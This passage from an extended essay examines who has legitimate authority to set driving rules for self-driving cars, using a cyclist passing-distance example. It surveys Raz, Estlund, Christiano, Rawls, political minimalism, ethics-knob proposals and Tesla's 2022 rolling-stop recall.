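In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He defends an answer he calls the service conception, which bases authority on what it does for the people under it. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right to tell me what to do*, sets out its main test, the "normal justification thesis". This thesis holds that authority is justified to the extent that people are more likely to do what they have reason to do if they follow its directives than if they rely on their own judgment.

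A human driver overtaking a cyclist at dusk already has a strong reason not to hurt him. But she is bad at judging distances on the far side of her car, and she does not know how far a gust of wind can push a bicycle. If the people who wrote the five-foot rule have measured both drivers' errors and the effect of wind, she will do better by following it than by guessing. Raz holds that the rule should then replace her own weighing of the reasons it already takes into account. If she treated it as one more consideration to balance against the others, she would be relying on her guesses again.

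Raz's second condition, which he calls the independence condition, is that getting the right answer must matter more than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker with an excellent record might choose a better husband for Marta than she would, but this gives the matchmaker no authority over whom she marries. So Marta's agency limits authority here, even when someone else knows better what is good for her.

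Choosing a passing distance is unlike choosing whom to marry, because what makes one gap better than another is mostly what happens to the cyclist, and few people express much of themselves in the choice. A rule that kept Marta off a winding coast road where only she was at risk would be much more like the matchmaker case. The added risk to Marta from the five-foot rule gives her some claim to decide, but that claim competes with the cyclist's claim not to be hit, and the condition doesn't include a way to compare the two. Someone who thinks of driving as part of who she is will consider more of the choices hers to make than someone who only wants to get home.

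A manufacturer's expertise may not be enough to give it authority over how its cars drive. A company whose cars have overtaken millions of cyclists may know better than any legislator how injuries change with passing distance. Its data could show that passing at five feet spares 12 cyclists and injures three passengers, but not whether that is a good exchange, or whether an injury to a paying passenger should count the same as an injury to a stranger. Raz believes that such questions have better and worse answers, so in principle a company might be good at answering those too. But it sells rides to passengers, not to the cyclists they overtake, and surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan suggest that customers prefer cars that put passengers first. That incentive makes the company a doubtful guide to what its customers owe other people, however good its data are.

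The service conception also assigns authority person by person, which has odd results. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz accepts that a government might have authority on drug safety over most of its citizens but not over an expert pharmacologist. By the same reasoning, a legislature's five-foot rule might bind Marta but not an engineer who knows that four and a half feet would be better, even though the engineer programs the cars. One reply is that uniformity is valuable in itself, because if every car leaves the same gap, cyclists can predict what the cars will do, so even the engineer serves them better by following the common rule. This is convincing for passing distances but less so for a choice that no other road user can observe, such as how much weight the software gives to an unlikely collision.

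Other critics think Raz's account is incomplete. If a foreign engineering institute writes better traffic rules than the national legislature does, the institute seems to pass Raz's main test, yet most people would deny that it may legislate for them. Raz can answer that an authority needs the power to make its rules effective, which the institute lacks. But that answer seems to imply that the institute could gain the right to legislate just by gaining the means to enforce its rules. Raz discusses the objection that political authority requires a special bond between rulers and ruled, and considers whether consent or membership of a community could form one. The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* that the normal justification thesis is not an adequate test of political legitimacy. Rondel (2012) says in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*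 that Raz cannot explain why a democratic decision might give people a reason to comply apart from the quality of its results.

### An equal say

The American philosopher David Estlund answers experts who claim power because they know best by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he argues that political power needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Rule by traffic engineers would fail that test. Even if engineers know more than other people, a citizen could reasonably suspect that they share some bias nobody has identified, perhaps because most of them drive to work.

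Estlund argues that a procedure must be fair and also have some tendency to reach good decisions. Tossing a coin to choose between three feet and five would treat both sides equally, but few people would accept it as a way to make traffic law. He thinks democracy has authority because reasonable people can accept it as fair and as better than chance. He compares it to a jury trial, where a jailer should not free a prisoner because he privately disagrees with the verdict, since a proper trial gives the verdict force even when the jury is mistaken. Similarly, a five-foot law would bind Marta even if four feet would have been wiser.

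Estlund also tries to repair the consent theory of authority. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help with the injured, and he refuses. Estlund holds that because the man is wrong to refuse, his refusal doesn't free him from her authority. Citizens, he argues, would likewise be wrong to refuse their consent to a decent democratic system. This is a large step from the crash, where the injured will die without help and only the attendant is in a position to organise it. A dispute over passing distances is less urgent, and several bodies could settle it.

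Thomas Christiano, another American philosopher, puts more weight on equality. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he starts from the fact that even honest people's judgment leans towards their own interests and experience. Drivers remember cyclists running red lights and cyclists remember cars brushing against them, so neither group would be wise to let the other decide alone. People can also see whether they have an equal say. A cyclist can tell whether she had a vote, even if she can't tell whether a complicated traffic policy gives her interests equal weight.

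Suppose Marta loses the vote and pays a mechanic to set her car back to three feet. On Christiano's account, she wrongs her fellow citizens by putting her judgment above theirs, even if three feet is the better distance. This explains why the other voters in particular have a complaint against her, which Raz's account leaves unclear.

The same commitment to equality limits the majority's authority. A legislature that let cars pass immigrant cyclists more closely than others would lose its authority over that matter, because it would be denying the equality that authority rests on. Christiano also thinks democratic authority weakens for a group that loses every vote. Cyclists could be such a group in a country where nearly everyone drives. They would have little to complain about if motorists accepted the burden of leaving five feet when passing, but if motorists voted for three feet, cyclists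 could fairly ask whether they ever had a chance of winning.

Legislatures rarely vote on such details, so a democratic account also has to cover delegation. A legislature can pass a statute that gives a transport agency power over vehicle safety, and the agency can set the passing distance at five feet. The agency's authority depends on the statute, and the legislature can revoke that authority. A legislature does not delegate the choice merely by failing to consider it. If a company then chooses the distance itself, it may be acting legally, but voters have not authorized it to make that choice.

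### Reasons that everyone could accept

A majority can follow a fair procedure and still impose its religion on everyone else. The American philosopher John Rawls proposed a test for the reasons behind political power as well as the procedure. According to *Political Liberalism* (1993), political power is used legitimately only when it accords with a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably be expected to endorse. This requires public reason, which means justifying decisions with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their wider moral or religious views. The fact that cyclists have no steel around them is such a reason, but the belief that God prefers us to travel under our own power is not. The claim that only total happiness matters also fails the test, because utilitarianism is another doctrine that reasonable people reject.

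Brändle and Schmidt (2021) apply this idea to self-driving cars. They rely on what Rawls called full reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their shared convictions until these fit together. They do not use his best-known device, in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society, because citizens may not all accept it. Their procedure has four steps, shown here for the cyclist rule.

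1. Find out which relevant commitments all reasonable citizens already share. This is partly a job for social scientists, and existing law is a good source. Citizens might share the beliefs that everyone has a right to get about and that nobody may impose a serious health risk on others.
2. Collect all the commitments that bear on the matter and try to make a system of them. The right to get about conflicts with the ban on imposing risk whenever a car overtakes a bicycle. Brändle and Schmidt consider a car that protects a cyclist by accepting a higher risk of hitting an object. Reducing harm is one reason for this, since the cyclist would probably suffer the worse injury. Fairness is another, because the car's user is the one who brings speed and mass to the road. The need for efficient transport may count against it.
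3. Treat every commitment as open to revision. People might decide that the right to get about does not include a right to overtake quickly, or that the ban on imposing risk has an exception for very small risks. Different revisions produce different systems, and possibly different passing distances.
4. Choose the system that is most plausible as a whole. The choice is never final, because new arguments or new crash data can reopen it.

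Brändle and Schmidt give two main reasons for basing the rules on grounds that citizens can accept. The first is stability. If the cyclists' and motorists' lobbies merely struck a bargain, whichever side gained power would reopen it, whereas people who accept the grounds for a rule have less reason to undo it. Carmakers also need rules that last. The second reason is political autonomy. A citizen who could have reached the rule from her own convictions is in a sense governing herself, even if she did not write it.

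The fourth step is the hardest because Marta and a cyclist might share every commitment on the list and still disagree about which system is most plausible, since they weigh mobility and safety differently. Brändle and Schmidt acknowledge that people can be wrong about these weights and about which commitments are shared, and call for more empirical research. Rawls expected public reason to leave several reasonable answers in many cases, and thought citizens could then choose among them by voting. For the cyclist rule, public reason might exclude a six-inch gap and a complete ban on overtaking, and leave a legislature to choose between three feet and five. It would limit what the decider may do, but would not establish who the decider is.

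If a society's shared commitments are few and vague, Brändle and Schmidt suggest holding self-driving cars to roughly the same rules as human drivers as a stopgap, letting the legislature make changes by majority vote, and adding rules for testing the cars and compensating victims. They have reservations about this, because traffic law relies on ideas such as "anticipatory driving" that are hard to turn into software, and the stopgap would waste the chance to adopt better rules that a machine could follow and a person could not. The stopgap also has a defect that matters more for authority. If the law for human drivers says only that they must pass at a safe distance, somebody has to turn "safe" into a number of feet, and without a further rule, an engineer at the company still makes that decision.

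Brändle and Schmidt also consider banning the cars. If citizens can't agree on how good a human driver the software must match, regulators have no standard for licensing it. If every car ran on utilitarian principles, a follower of Kant might feel unable to ride in one, and be cut off from transport as the cars became universal. Even a society with rich shared values might choose a ban if nobody could verify that software trained on data follows those values. Some rules are easier to verify than others. An inspector can measure the gap between a car and a dummy cyclist on a test track without knowing how the software works, but would find it much harder to check whether the software has learned to treat one kind of person as less important than another.

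### Serving the community's ends

Rawls's shared commitments are still moral ones. In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez argue for a sharper separation between moral and political thinking, a view they call political minimalism. A person thinking morally asks what *I* should do about other people's interests, treating those interests as ends and not merely as means to her own, while a person thinking politically asks what *we* should do about our ends, given the means we have. On this view, good politics is whatever serves the political community's ultimate ends, such as order, wellbeing, freedom and justice, according to how that community ranks them.

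A lawmaker who takes this view treats citizens' moral opinions as social facts, like the number of people who own bicycles, and does not look for the morally correct passing distance. If a law would outrage half the country, that is relevant because the law may fail, and because protecting people's moral convictions may be one of the community's ends. The opinions themselves do not settle what she should do. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues also reject calculating policy from individual preferences. They think the community's general ends are more than a sum of what its members want, because those ends include a plan for making different aims compatible.

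Their example is pedestrians. A community that wants to save lives on the road can usually do so best by protecting the weaker side, so a parliament may require software to give priority to pedestrians. They argue that this would not favour one part of society over another, because everyone sometimes walks and sometimes rides in a car. The argument is weaker for cyclists, because many people never ride a bicycle and the five-foot rule burdens them without a matching benefit. A lawmaker could still defend the rule by pointing to the injuries it prevents overall, but she could not say that the same people gain and lose from it.

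Political minimalism leads Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues to oppose letting each company run its cars by its own "code of ethics". They want society to treat all the self-driving cars in a territory as a single fleet under common rules. They also suggest that researchers could ask people to think about the values of their community and the public good, rather than judge imaginary crashes by their personal morality. Researchers could do this, for example, at conferences where citizens deliberate with experts.

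However, this theory does not explain what gives anyone the right to decide. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues say that any number of people can take up the political question, including one person thinking alone. So a planner who correctly identified the community's ends, and found that a passing distance of five feet served them best, would have a good political answer, but that would not give her the right to impose it. They also say that finding out what a community's ends are, and how it ranks them, is mainly an empirical matter that their theory does not try to settle. But people who disagree about passing distances often disagree about that ranking, and someone has to be entitled to declare which ranking is the community's. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues suggest that their criterion can be used to compare procedures for doing this, including different kinds of democracy, but they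 would still need something like Christiano's or Estlund's argument to establish a right to decide.

### An accepted rule may still be immoral

Suppose a town votes to let self-driving cars pass as close as two feet from food-delivery riders. The riders hold up traffic, and most of them are recent immigrants who cannot vote. The measure wins easily, and hardly anyone protests.

Keeling's warning that a society might agree on immoral rules applies to this town. It is part of his objection to calling the design of self-driving cars a problem of "social choice", as Himmelreich did in 2018. In social choice theory, a procedure turns everyone's preferences into a collective ranking. If the right driving rule were whatever such a procedure produced, preferences alone would determine it. Keeling argues that people can also appeal to moral reasons. If killing someone really is worse than letting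 someone die, that is a reason to build the difference into the software, even if society doesn't recognise it or votes against it. Other considerations may still outweigh that reason.

The two-foot rule is clearly unjust, and an adequate account of authority should give grounds for objecting to it. Christiano's does, because the town has denied the riders' equality. Political minimalism has more difficulty, because the rule may serve the town's ends very well if the town ranks quick journeys far above the safety of outsiders. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues allow people to condemn a political decision on moral grounds, but they hold that politics comes first from the political point of view and morality from the moral one. They add that the political view should usually prevail in regulating these cars. The riders would have to hope that the town's ends, properly understood, include their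 safety. Brändle and Schmidt suspect that minimalism may be unable to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate authority, although they leave the full argument for another occasion.

Their own proposal is meant to reconcile Keeling with Himmelreich. They read Himmelreich as possibly caring only whether the public in fact accepts a rule, and Keeling as possibly judging rules by a moral theory that many citizens reject, though they admit that both readings are open to question. They combine moral justification and public acceptance in a single process, in which citizens start from moral commitments they already share and work out what these imply. The resulting rule has a moral basis, as Keeling wants, and that basis does not belong to any one doctrine, which answers Himmelreich's concern about reasonable pluralism.

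This refutes the idea that acceptance alone is enough. The townspeople probably believe that nobody should face greater danger because of where they were born. Once they see that this belief conflicts with the two-foot rule, they have to give up one of them, and the belief is much more plausible than the rule. So the rule fails by the town's own standards, even though the town voted for it.

Brändle and Schmidt's procedure does not fully answer Keeling, who thinks that a moral reason has weight even if society doesn't share it. In their procedure, a consideration counts only if citizens share it or if something they share supports it. If the townspeople had no commitment to equal safety, the third step would allow them to revise their views, but none of their existing commitments would give them a reason to. A follower of Rawls can reply that such people are not "reasonable" in his sense,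 because reasonable citizens regard one another as free and equal. This reply protects the riders, at least if they count as citizens, but only by putting a moral requirement into the definition of "reasonable". Keeling could fairly say that this requirement is there because it is right, not because the town accepts it.

A better settlement is to accept that a rule can be legitimate without being morally correct. Suppose that the morally best distance is six feet and that a fair legislature chooses five after an open debate. Keeling is right that there is a moral reason to object, and a cyclist can act on it by campaigning for six. The carmakers should still program five. The two-foot rule is different because it is so unjust that the town has no authority to impose it. Moral argument can therefore show that a legitimate rule needs changing and, in extreme cases, that a rule was never legitimate.

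### Four questions

The accounts disagree about where authority comes from, but they share four questions that can be asked of any driving rule. The first is who decided. Locke's traveller consents to a government's laws, not to whatever she meets on the road, and nobody can apply Raz's test without knowing whose judgment they are supposed to trust. The second is what entitles them to decide. It might be the consent of the people at risk, proven expertise where expertise is what counts, or a power that voters have delegated. The third, which follows from Rawls's principle, is whether the people who bear the risk could accept the reasons for the rule. The fourth is whether people can contest the decision. A cyclist who loses every vote needs a way to do this, and so does anyone who agrees with Keeling that the public has accepted something immoral.

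Two organizations can set the same passing distance but have very different claims to legitimate authority. In a hypothetical case, a carmaker increases its cars' passing distance from three feet to five in an overnight software update, and a transport agency requires the same change by regulation.

| Question | Overnight update | Agency regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | A software team that the public cannot identify | Officials who sign the regulation |
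| By what mandate? | The company's control of its own product, and whatever its customers agreed to | A statute that gives the agency power over vehicle safety |
| With what reasons? | A release note that mentions "smoother overtaking" | A published estimate of 12 fewer injured cyclists and three more injured passengers, with an argument that the exchange is fair |
| How can people contest it? | Customers can complain or leave | Anyone can comment on the draft, sue, or lobby the legislature |

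The company could improve its answers by publishing the injury estimate and inviting cyclists to comment before the update, and the agency could make its own worse by hiding the estimate or exceeding its statute. A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. An agency with no power over passing distances can only give advice, however well it explains itself. If it has that power but gives no reasons, Marta may have to accept the rule, and neither she nor a court can tell whether the officials weighed her three injured passengers.

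## Should passengers choose how their own car drives?

Marta wanted her car to pass cyclists at three feet, whatever other people's cars did. A carmaker could satisfy her by adding a personal ethics setting, a control that lets users choose how the car weighs their own safety against that of others. The usual alternative is a mandatory ethics setting, a single weighting that the law requires in all cars and that users cannot change. People who favour personal settings mostly appeal to agency, while critics mostly point to what happens when everyone chooses separately.

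### Paternalism by design

The philosopher Jason Millar was an early advocate of leaving the choice to the user. His best-known example is the tunnel problem, published on the robotics website Robohub in 2014. A self-driving car is about to enter a narrow tunnel on a mountain road when a child runs out, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can go straight and kill the child, or swerve into the rock and kill its passenger. Few of the many people already discussing what a car should do in such a case were asking who should decide.

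Quartz's *Should your driverless car kill you to save a child* compares the passenger with a hospital patient. A patient with cancer decides whether to have chemotherapy, and doctors respect her decision within reason, even if they would have chosen differently. On this view, designers who decide the answer to the tunnel problem subject drivers to "paternalism by design".

Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for that person's own good. The charge of paternalism fits a designer who makes every car protect its passenger, even a grandmother who would much rather die than kill a child. It fits poorly if the designer makes every car save the child, because he is then overriding the passenger's choice for the child's sake. A decision about chemotherapy mostly affects the patient, and no hospital would let her take another patient's kidney. The comparison with medical decisions therefore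 supports a right to accept extra risk for the sake of others much better than it supports a right to pass risk on to them. Even the right to accept risk has limits if the grandmother is travelling with her grandson, since her setting then endangers him too.

Millar later described technologies that carry out moral choices for people as "moral proxies". He held that users and owners should keep responsibility for those choices, and that designers should make reasonable efforts to include options "allowing the choice to be left to the user". *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) quotes that advice and works out what such an option could look like.

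### How the knob would work

In its simplest form, the knob has three settings. On the altruistic setting, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people. On the egoistic setting, it always saves its passengers. On the impartial setting, it minimises the number of deaths. A user could turn the knob when circumstances change, for instance when a child gets in.

Three positions are enough only if it is certain who will die. Because the software usually has only probabilities, Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns smoothly from 0 to 1. The passenger's life has weight *x*, and anyone else's has weight *y* = 1 − *x*. The software scores each manoeuvre by multiplying the weight on the endangered person's life by the probability that the person dies, and the car takes the manoeuvre with the lower score.

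In their example, the passenger sets the knob to 0.6, which gives the passenger's life a weight of 0.6 and the pedestrian's a weight of 0.4. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves because that score is lower. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, going straight would score 0.28 and the car would go straight, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

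Now take an invented case in which swerving gives the passenger a 30% risk of death and staying on course gives a pedestrian a 60% risk. If *w* is the weight on the passenger, the car swerves when

0.3*w* < 0.6(1 − *w*),

which simplifies to *w* < 2/3.

| Weight on the passenger | Score for swerving | Score for staying | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.48 | Swerves |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.30 | Swerves |
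| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | Swerves |
| 2/3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Tie |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.12 | Stays on course |

At two thirds, the passenger counts her own life as worth two pedestrians' lives, which exactly offsets the pedestrian's risk being twice hers. If *p* is the passenger's risk from swerving and *q* is the pedestrian's risk from staying, the car swerves when *w* is below *q* / (*p* + *q*). In the first version of the example from Contissa and colleagues, the threshold is 0.9 / 1.4, or about 0.64, so a car set to 0.6 swerves. In the second, it is 0.7 / 1.2, or about 0.58, so the same car stays on course. Contissa and colleagues report the same results.

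The number of people at risk also matters, because the formula multiplies each score by it. Suppose a mother has set her knob to 0.6 and puts her daughter in the back seat. In the invented case, swerving now endangers two people and scores 0.36, against 0.24 for staying. Her car would now hit the pedestrian instead of swerving, even though she hasn't touched the knob.

Extreme settings produce results that few people would defend. Contissa and colleagues consider a passenger who gives her own life a weight of 0.95. Her car would kill a pedestrian for certain rather than expose her to a 10% risk of death. They doubt that the law would accept this and leave it to each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow.

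Himmelreich's doubts about crash dilemmas also apply to the knob, since such a dilemma may never arise. In an interview in Justice Everywhere's *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, he calls trade-offs about risk the bigger problem.

The same arithmetic applies to those trade-offs, where the knob would matter every day. In Marta's country, widening the gap from three feet to five prevents 12 cyclist injuries a year and causes three more passenger injuries. If all injuries are equally serious, a car leaves five feet when 3*w* < 12(1 − *w*), or when *w* is below 0.8. A passenger who values herself above four cyclists would get the three-foot gap. If every passenger chose such a setting, cyclists would lose all the benefit of the wider gap.

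The knob also leaves the designer some power, because the user sets only the weights, while the designer chooses the formula that combines the risks. Suppose going straight gives one pedestrian a 90% risk of death, while swerving gives each of three bystanders a 60% risk. Software that adds up the risks goes straight, because 0.9 expected deaths is fewer than 1.8. Software that follows maximin, as Leben proposes, swerves, because the highest risk to any one person is then 60% rather than 90%. Contissa and colleagues find that result counterintuitive. Someone who did not know which of the four people she would be should prefer a 22.5% risk of death (0.9 / 4) to a 45% risk (1.8 / 4). That is a good argument for adding up the risks, but the designer still makes that choice for the user. If it is paternalistic for designers to settle hard moral questions, the knob does not fully remove the paternalism.

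### Who answers for the setting?

Contissa and colleagues think the knob has a legal advantage because it returns the choice to someone whose own life is in danger. They compare three kinds of car in three crash dilemmas. In each dilemma, the car kills one or more pedestrians if it stays on course.

| The choice | Human driver stays on course | Programmer makes the car stay on course | Passenger has an ethical knob |
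|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians or one bystander | Defensible, because the driver lets people die instead of actively killing someone | Doubtful, because the programmer deliberately chose the larger number of deaths | The setting has no effect, and the car should minimise deaths |
| One pedestrian or the passenger | Defensible as necessity | Controversial, because the programmer is not in danger | Necessity may excuse a selfish setting |
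| Several pedestrians or the passenger | Defensible as necessity | Not defensible in any jurisdiction | Necessity may excuse a selfish setting |

Necessity is a defence for someone who harms another person to escape a serious danger. Its details vary between countries, but Contissa and colleagues identify two common requirements. The danger must be present, unavoidable by other means and not caused by the person facing it, and the harm must be proportionate to the danger. Necessity removes only criminal liability, so the passenger might still have to pay compensation.

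The knob fits the first requirement badly. A driver who swerves towards a pedestrian to avoid a truck is in danger at that moment, but a passenger who sets her knob to "egoistic" in the garage is not. Contissa and colleagues reply that she anticipated the danger when she chose the setting. But they also hold that choosing in advance removes the difference between killing and letting die, which is why neither the programmer nor the passenger may choose to let several pedestrians die in the first dilemma. It is awkward to treat the passenger's choice as a calm decision made beforehand in that argument and as an emergency response when applying necessity, though a court could do so if it had a reason.

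The second requirement may rule out selfish settings in many cases. Contissa and colleagues imagine a passenger who values her own life 99 times as highly as another person's, so her car would kill someone for certain to spare her a 2% risk of death. They question whether necessity could apply in such a case, and suggest that selfish users should at least pay higher insurance premiums or get less cover.

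An insurance premium for selfish settings would make the people who choose them bear some of the cost of their choice, and it would help to pay victims. But rich people could afford those settings more easily than others could. A cyclist might also reasonably object that the motorist paid an insurance company for the right to pass close to him, when the motorist needed the cyclist's consent.

### When everyone chooses for themselves

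Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who favour a mandatory setting, argue that letting people choose their own would leave those people worse off. As Bracanović summarises their reasoning in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, some people would begin with a "moral" setting that could sacrifice them to save a greater number, but would switch once they noticed that people with selfish settings were taking advantage of them. In the end nobody would be willing to make the sacrifice, and more people would die in traffic.

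This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, yet everyone does worse when all act selfishly than when all cooperate. In the invented payoffs that follow, Ana and Ben each choose a setting. Ana's number comes first, and a higher number means that person is safer on the road.

| | Ben chooses impartial | Ben chooses selfish |
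|---|---|---|
| **Ana chooses impartial** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ana chooses selfish** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Ben chooses the impartial setting, Ana gets 4 by choosing selfish and 3 by choosing impartial. If Ben chooses selfish, she gets 2 by choosing selfish and 1 by choosing impartial. She is safer with the selfish setting whatever Ben chooses, and the same is true for him. So they both choose selfish and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if they both chose impartial.

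All four pairs of numbers follow from the assumption that switching to a selfish setting gives the switcher one point and takes two from the other person. If it took only half a point, both people would have 3.5 points after both switched, and free choice would do no harm. So the argument holds only if selfish settings take more safety from others than they give to their users. The cyclist example meets this condition, since three feet spares three passengers and injures 12 cyclists. A setting that made the car brake more gently for its passenger's comfort might not meet it.

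The argument also assumes that Ana cares mainly about her own safety. If she gave Ben's loss more than half the weight of her own gain, she would keep the impartial setting. Some evidence suggests that many people are less generous than that. Bracanović cites a poll in which 64% of participants said they would sacrifice even a child to save themselves, and *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) reports that people are reluctant to buy cars that might sacrifice them. But the British and Japanese answers in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* suggest that selfishness varies between countries.

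Ana and Ben must also be unable to make a deal and check that the other keeps it. That is realistic for strangers in traffic, who cannot see each other's settings.

The most troublesome assumption is that Ana and Ben are in the same position. Suppose everyone in Marta's country cycles as often as they ride in cars. Total injuries are 24 a year if cars leave three feet when overtaking cyclists and 15 if they leave five, so everyone is safer if all cars leave five. Yet Marta is safest if her own car leaves three, because the cars that overtake her when she cycles are other people's. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, and a rule that binds everyone would benefit her.

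If Marta never cycles, she gains nothing from other cars leaving cyclists more room. The five-foot rule makes her a little less safe in order to make cyclists much safer. There may be an excellent case for the rule, based on fairness or the total number of injuries, but the rule is not in her interest. Gogoll and Müller's argument works better for pedestrians because nearly every passenger is sometimes a pedestrian, although some people walk along busy roads far more than others.

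Gogoll and Müller conclude that the government should prescribe a mandatory setting, preferably as an industry standard that binds manufacturers directly. They sum it up in the maxim "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" On Raz's account, authority would be appropriate here, because people who want safer roads could not get them by each relying on their own judgment.

But the argument shows only that some common rule is better than none. A rule requiring four feet might also be better for everyone than leaving each passenger to choose, and so might one requiring six. Gogoll and Müller's maxim selects one of these rules by counting all harm equally, which reasonable people dispute. Someone could accept every number in the payoff table and still want the law to give more protection to children, or to people who didn't choose a dangerous vehicle. The prisoner's dilemma is a reason to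 make a public decision about the setting, but it doesn't determine what the setting should be.

A mandatory setting could also put people off buying self-driving cars, as the surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan suggested. If it did, the best rule might favour passengers slightly. A legislature would then have to ask people outside the cars to accept more risk so that passengers would be willing to buy them.

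### No ethics setting at all

Bracanović rejects both kinds of setting and proposes that cars have no preprogrammed rules for choosing one human life over another. He concedes that an impartial mandatory setting would save more lives, but thinks it would do too much moral damage.

In arguing against personal settings, he assumes that most people would choose selfish ones. He argues that a selfish passenger uses other people merely as a means, which Immanuel Kant held to be wrong. It is fine to use a delivery driver as a means of getting a pizza, since the driver has agreed and earns a wage. But nobody can presume that the driver also agrees to be run over to keep a self-driving car from hitting the back of a truck.

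This objection covers fewer cases than Bracanović suggests. In the truck case, the passenger does use the driver, because the driver's body stops the car. But hitting the child in the tunnel does nothing for the passenger, who would be just as safe if she had never run out. Going straight may still be wrong, but the passenger is treating her as an obstacle, not using her. Most of the harm that a selfish setting would cause on ordinary roads is of this second kind. For example, when a car squeezes past a cyclist, his presence does not help the passengers.

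Bracanović argues that a mandatory setting would deprive people of moral agency just when they most need it. He also thinks it would frighten them. He compares it with a hospital that kills one healthy visitor and gives his organs to five dying patients. Most utilitarians reject this, he says, because people would live in fear and stay away from hospitals once the practice became known. A car that sacrifices whoever happens to be outnumbered would likewise leave a person's life to chance, and far more people use roads than have routine tests in hospital.

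The comparison works best for a bystander on the pavement who was safe until the car swerved towards him, just as the hospital visitor was safe until the doctors chose him. It works less well if all the people concerned were already in the car's path or inside it, because one of them was going to die whatever the software did. A rule that lowered everyone's risk might also reassure people. Bracanović considers this reply and says that people may care more about other things, such as protecting their families, than about statistics. He describes his argument as conceptual and does not claim to know how frightened people would be.

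He also considers letting citizens vote to give up some autonomy for safer roads, but objects that a majority can be wrong, as in disputes over abortion or capital punishment. That is true, but a fair vote could make an impartial setting legitimate without making it morally correct, as with the cyclists' five feet.

The larger difficulty is that a car without an ethics setting still has to leave some distance when it overtakes a cyclist, and if neither an official nor a passenger chooses that distance, an engineer does. The proposal is a reasonable rule for crash dilemmas, where it might mean braking in lane, and many people may prefer it, but it does little to help Marta.

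### A limited choice

Some philosophers look for a compromise in which the law sets limits and passengers choose within them. One reason for limits is liability. Contissa and colleagues cite the philosopher Patrick Lin, a critic of adjustable ethics settings, for the view that a manufacturer is also liable if it designs a knob that permits an illegal choice. A company therefore cannot escape responsibility by saying that the customer turned the knob, because the company decided which settings the knob would have.

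In *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings*, Formosa (2022) defends mandated default settings with limited control for the user. He draws on research into choice architecture, which is how the presentation of options affects what people choose. Defaults matter because many people never change them. Whether a car arrives with the weight on its passenger set to 0.5 or 0.8, a busy buyer may leave it there for years without anyone having decided that she wanted that setting.

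The limits on users' choices can matter even more than the default. Suppose a regulator sets the default at 0.5 and lets users choose anything from 0.3 to 0.6. In the case with risks of 30% and 60%, the threshold is two thirds, so every permitted setting makes the car swerve. Every permitted setting also gives the cyclist five feet. The user's choice affects the outcome only if the other person's risk is between about 0.43 and 1.5 times her own. The two risks are then fairly close, and it is plausible to leave the decision to her. Otherwise, the regulator's range determines the outcome. If the regulator raised the upper limit to 0.9, she could choose to pass the cyclist at three feet.

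This kind of compromise combines agency with authority, but someone must still have the right to set the range. It also needs a reason to leave any choice to the user. One modest reason is that people differ in ways a common rule cannot anticipate. A passenger with a spinal injury may want her car to brake gently, even if every trip takes longer. She knows more about her injury than any regulator does, and her preference places little burden on other people.

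In *No wheel but a dial* (2022), Himmelreich argues that the existing arguments for passenger settings and for mandatory settings both fail. He uses what is valuable in them to work out requirements for any regulation of how the cars drive, and proposes a form of passenger setting designed to meet those requirements. His view is hard to place on either side because he rejects Millar's reasons for a dial but not dials themselves, and treats the critics' worries as conditions that a good dial should meet.

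It also fits the rest of his work. In his interview with Justice Everywhere, he says that trade-offs about risk need to be addressed on a social level. A society can decide how much risk a car may impose on cyclists and still leave passengers free to choose a slower or more cautious ride than the law requires. The dial is also more useful if it governs everyday driving, such as how the car passes a school, because a passenger may never face a tunnel problem.

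### Tesla's driving profiles

Tesla already gives drivers a setting that shifts risk between road users, although it isn't described as a choice about lives. In 2021 the company added three profiles, called Chill, Average and Assertive, to the test version of Full Self-Driving. In Assertive, the car followed the vehicle in front more closely and changed lanes more often to gain speed. Tesla also told drivers that in the more aggressive profiles the car might perform "rolling stops", driving slowly through a stop sign without halting.

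Tesla let its cars roll through all-way stops only in conditions it considered safe. A car could do so at up to 5.6 miles per hour if the roads had speed limits of 30 miles per hour or less and it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction. Many human drivers also roll through stop signs, but this is illegal because a stop sign requires a complete stop.

After meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled rolling stops through a software update. NHTSA was concerned that failing to stop could increase the risk of a crash. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature.

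The recall shows how a regulator can limit a setting without abolishing it, since drivers kept their profiles and lost only the rolling-stop option. It also supports the view that a company is responsible for the choices it offers. Every driver who selected a profile with rolling stops had agreed to them, but this did not satisfy NHTSA because pedestrians had not agreed. Tesla had also written the violation into software for tens of thousands of cars, whereas a human driver who rolls through a stop sign controls only one.

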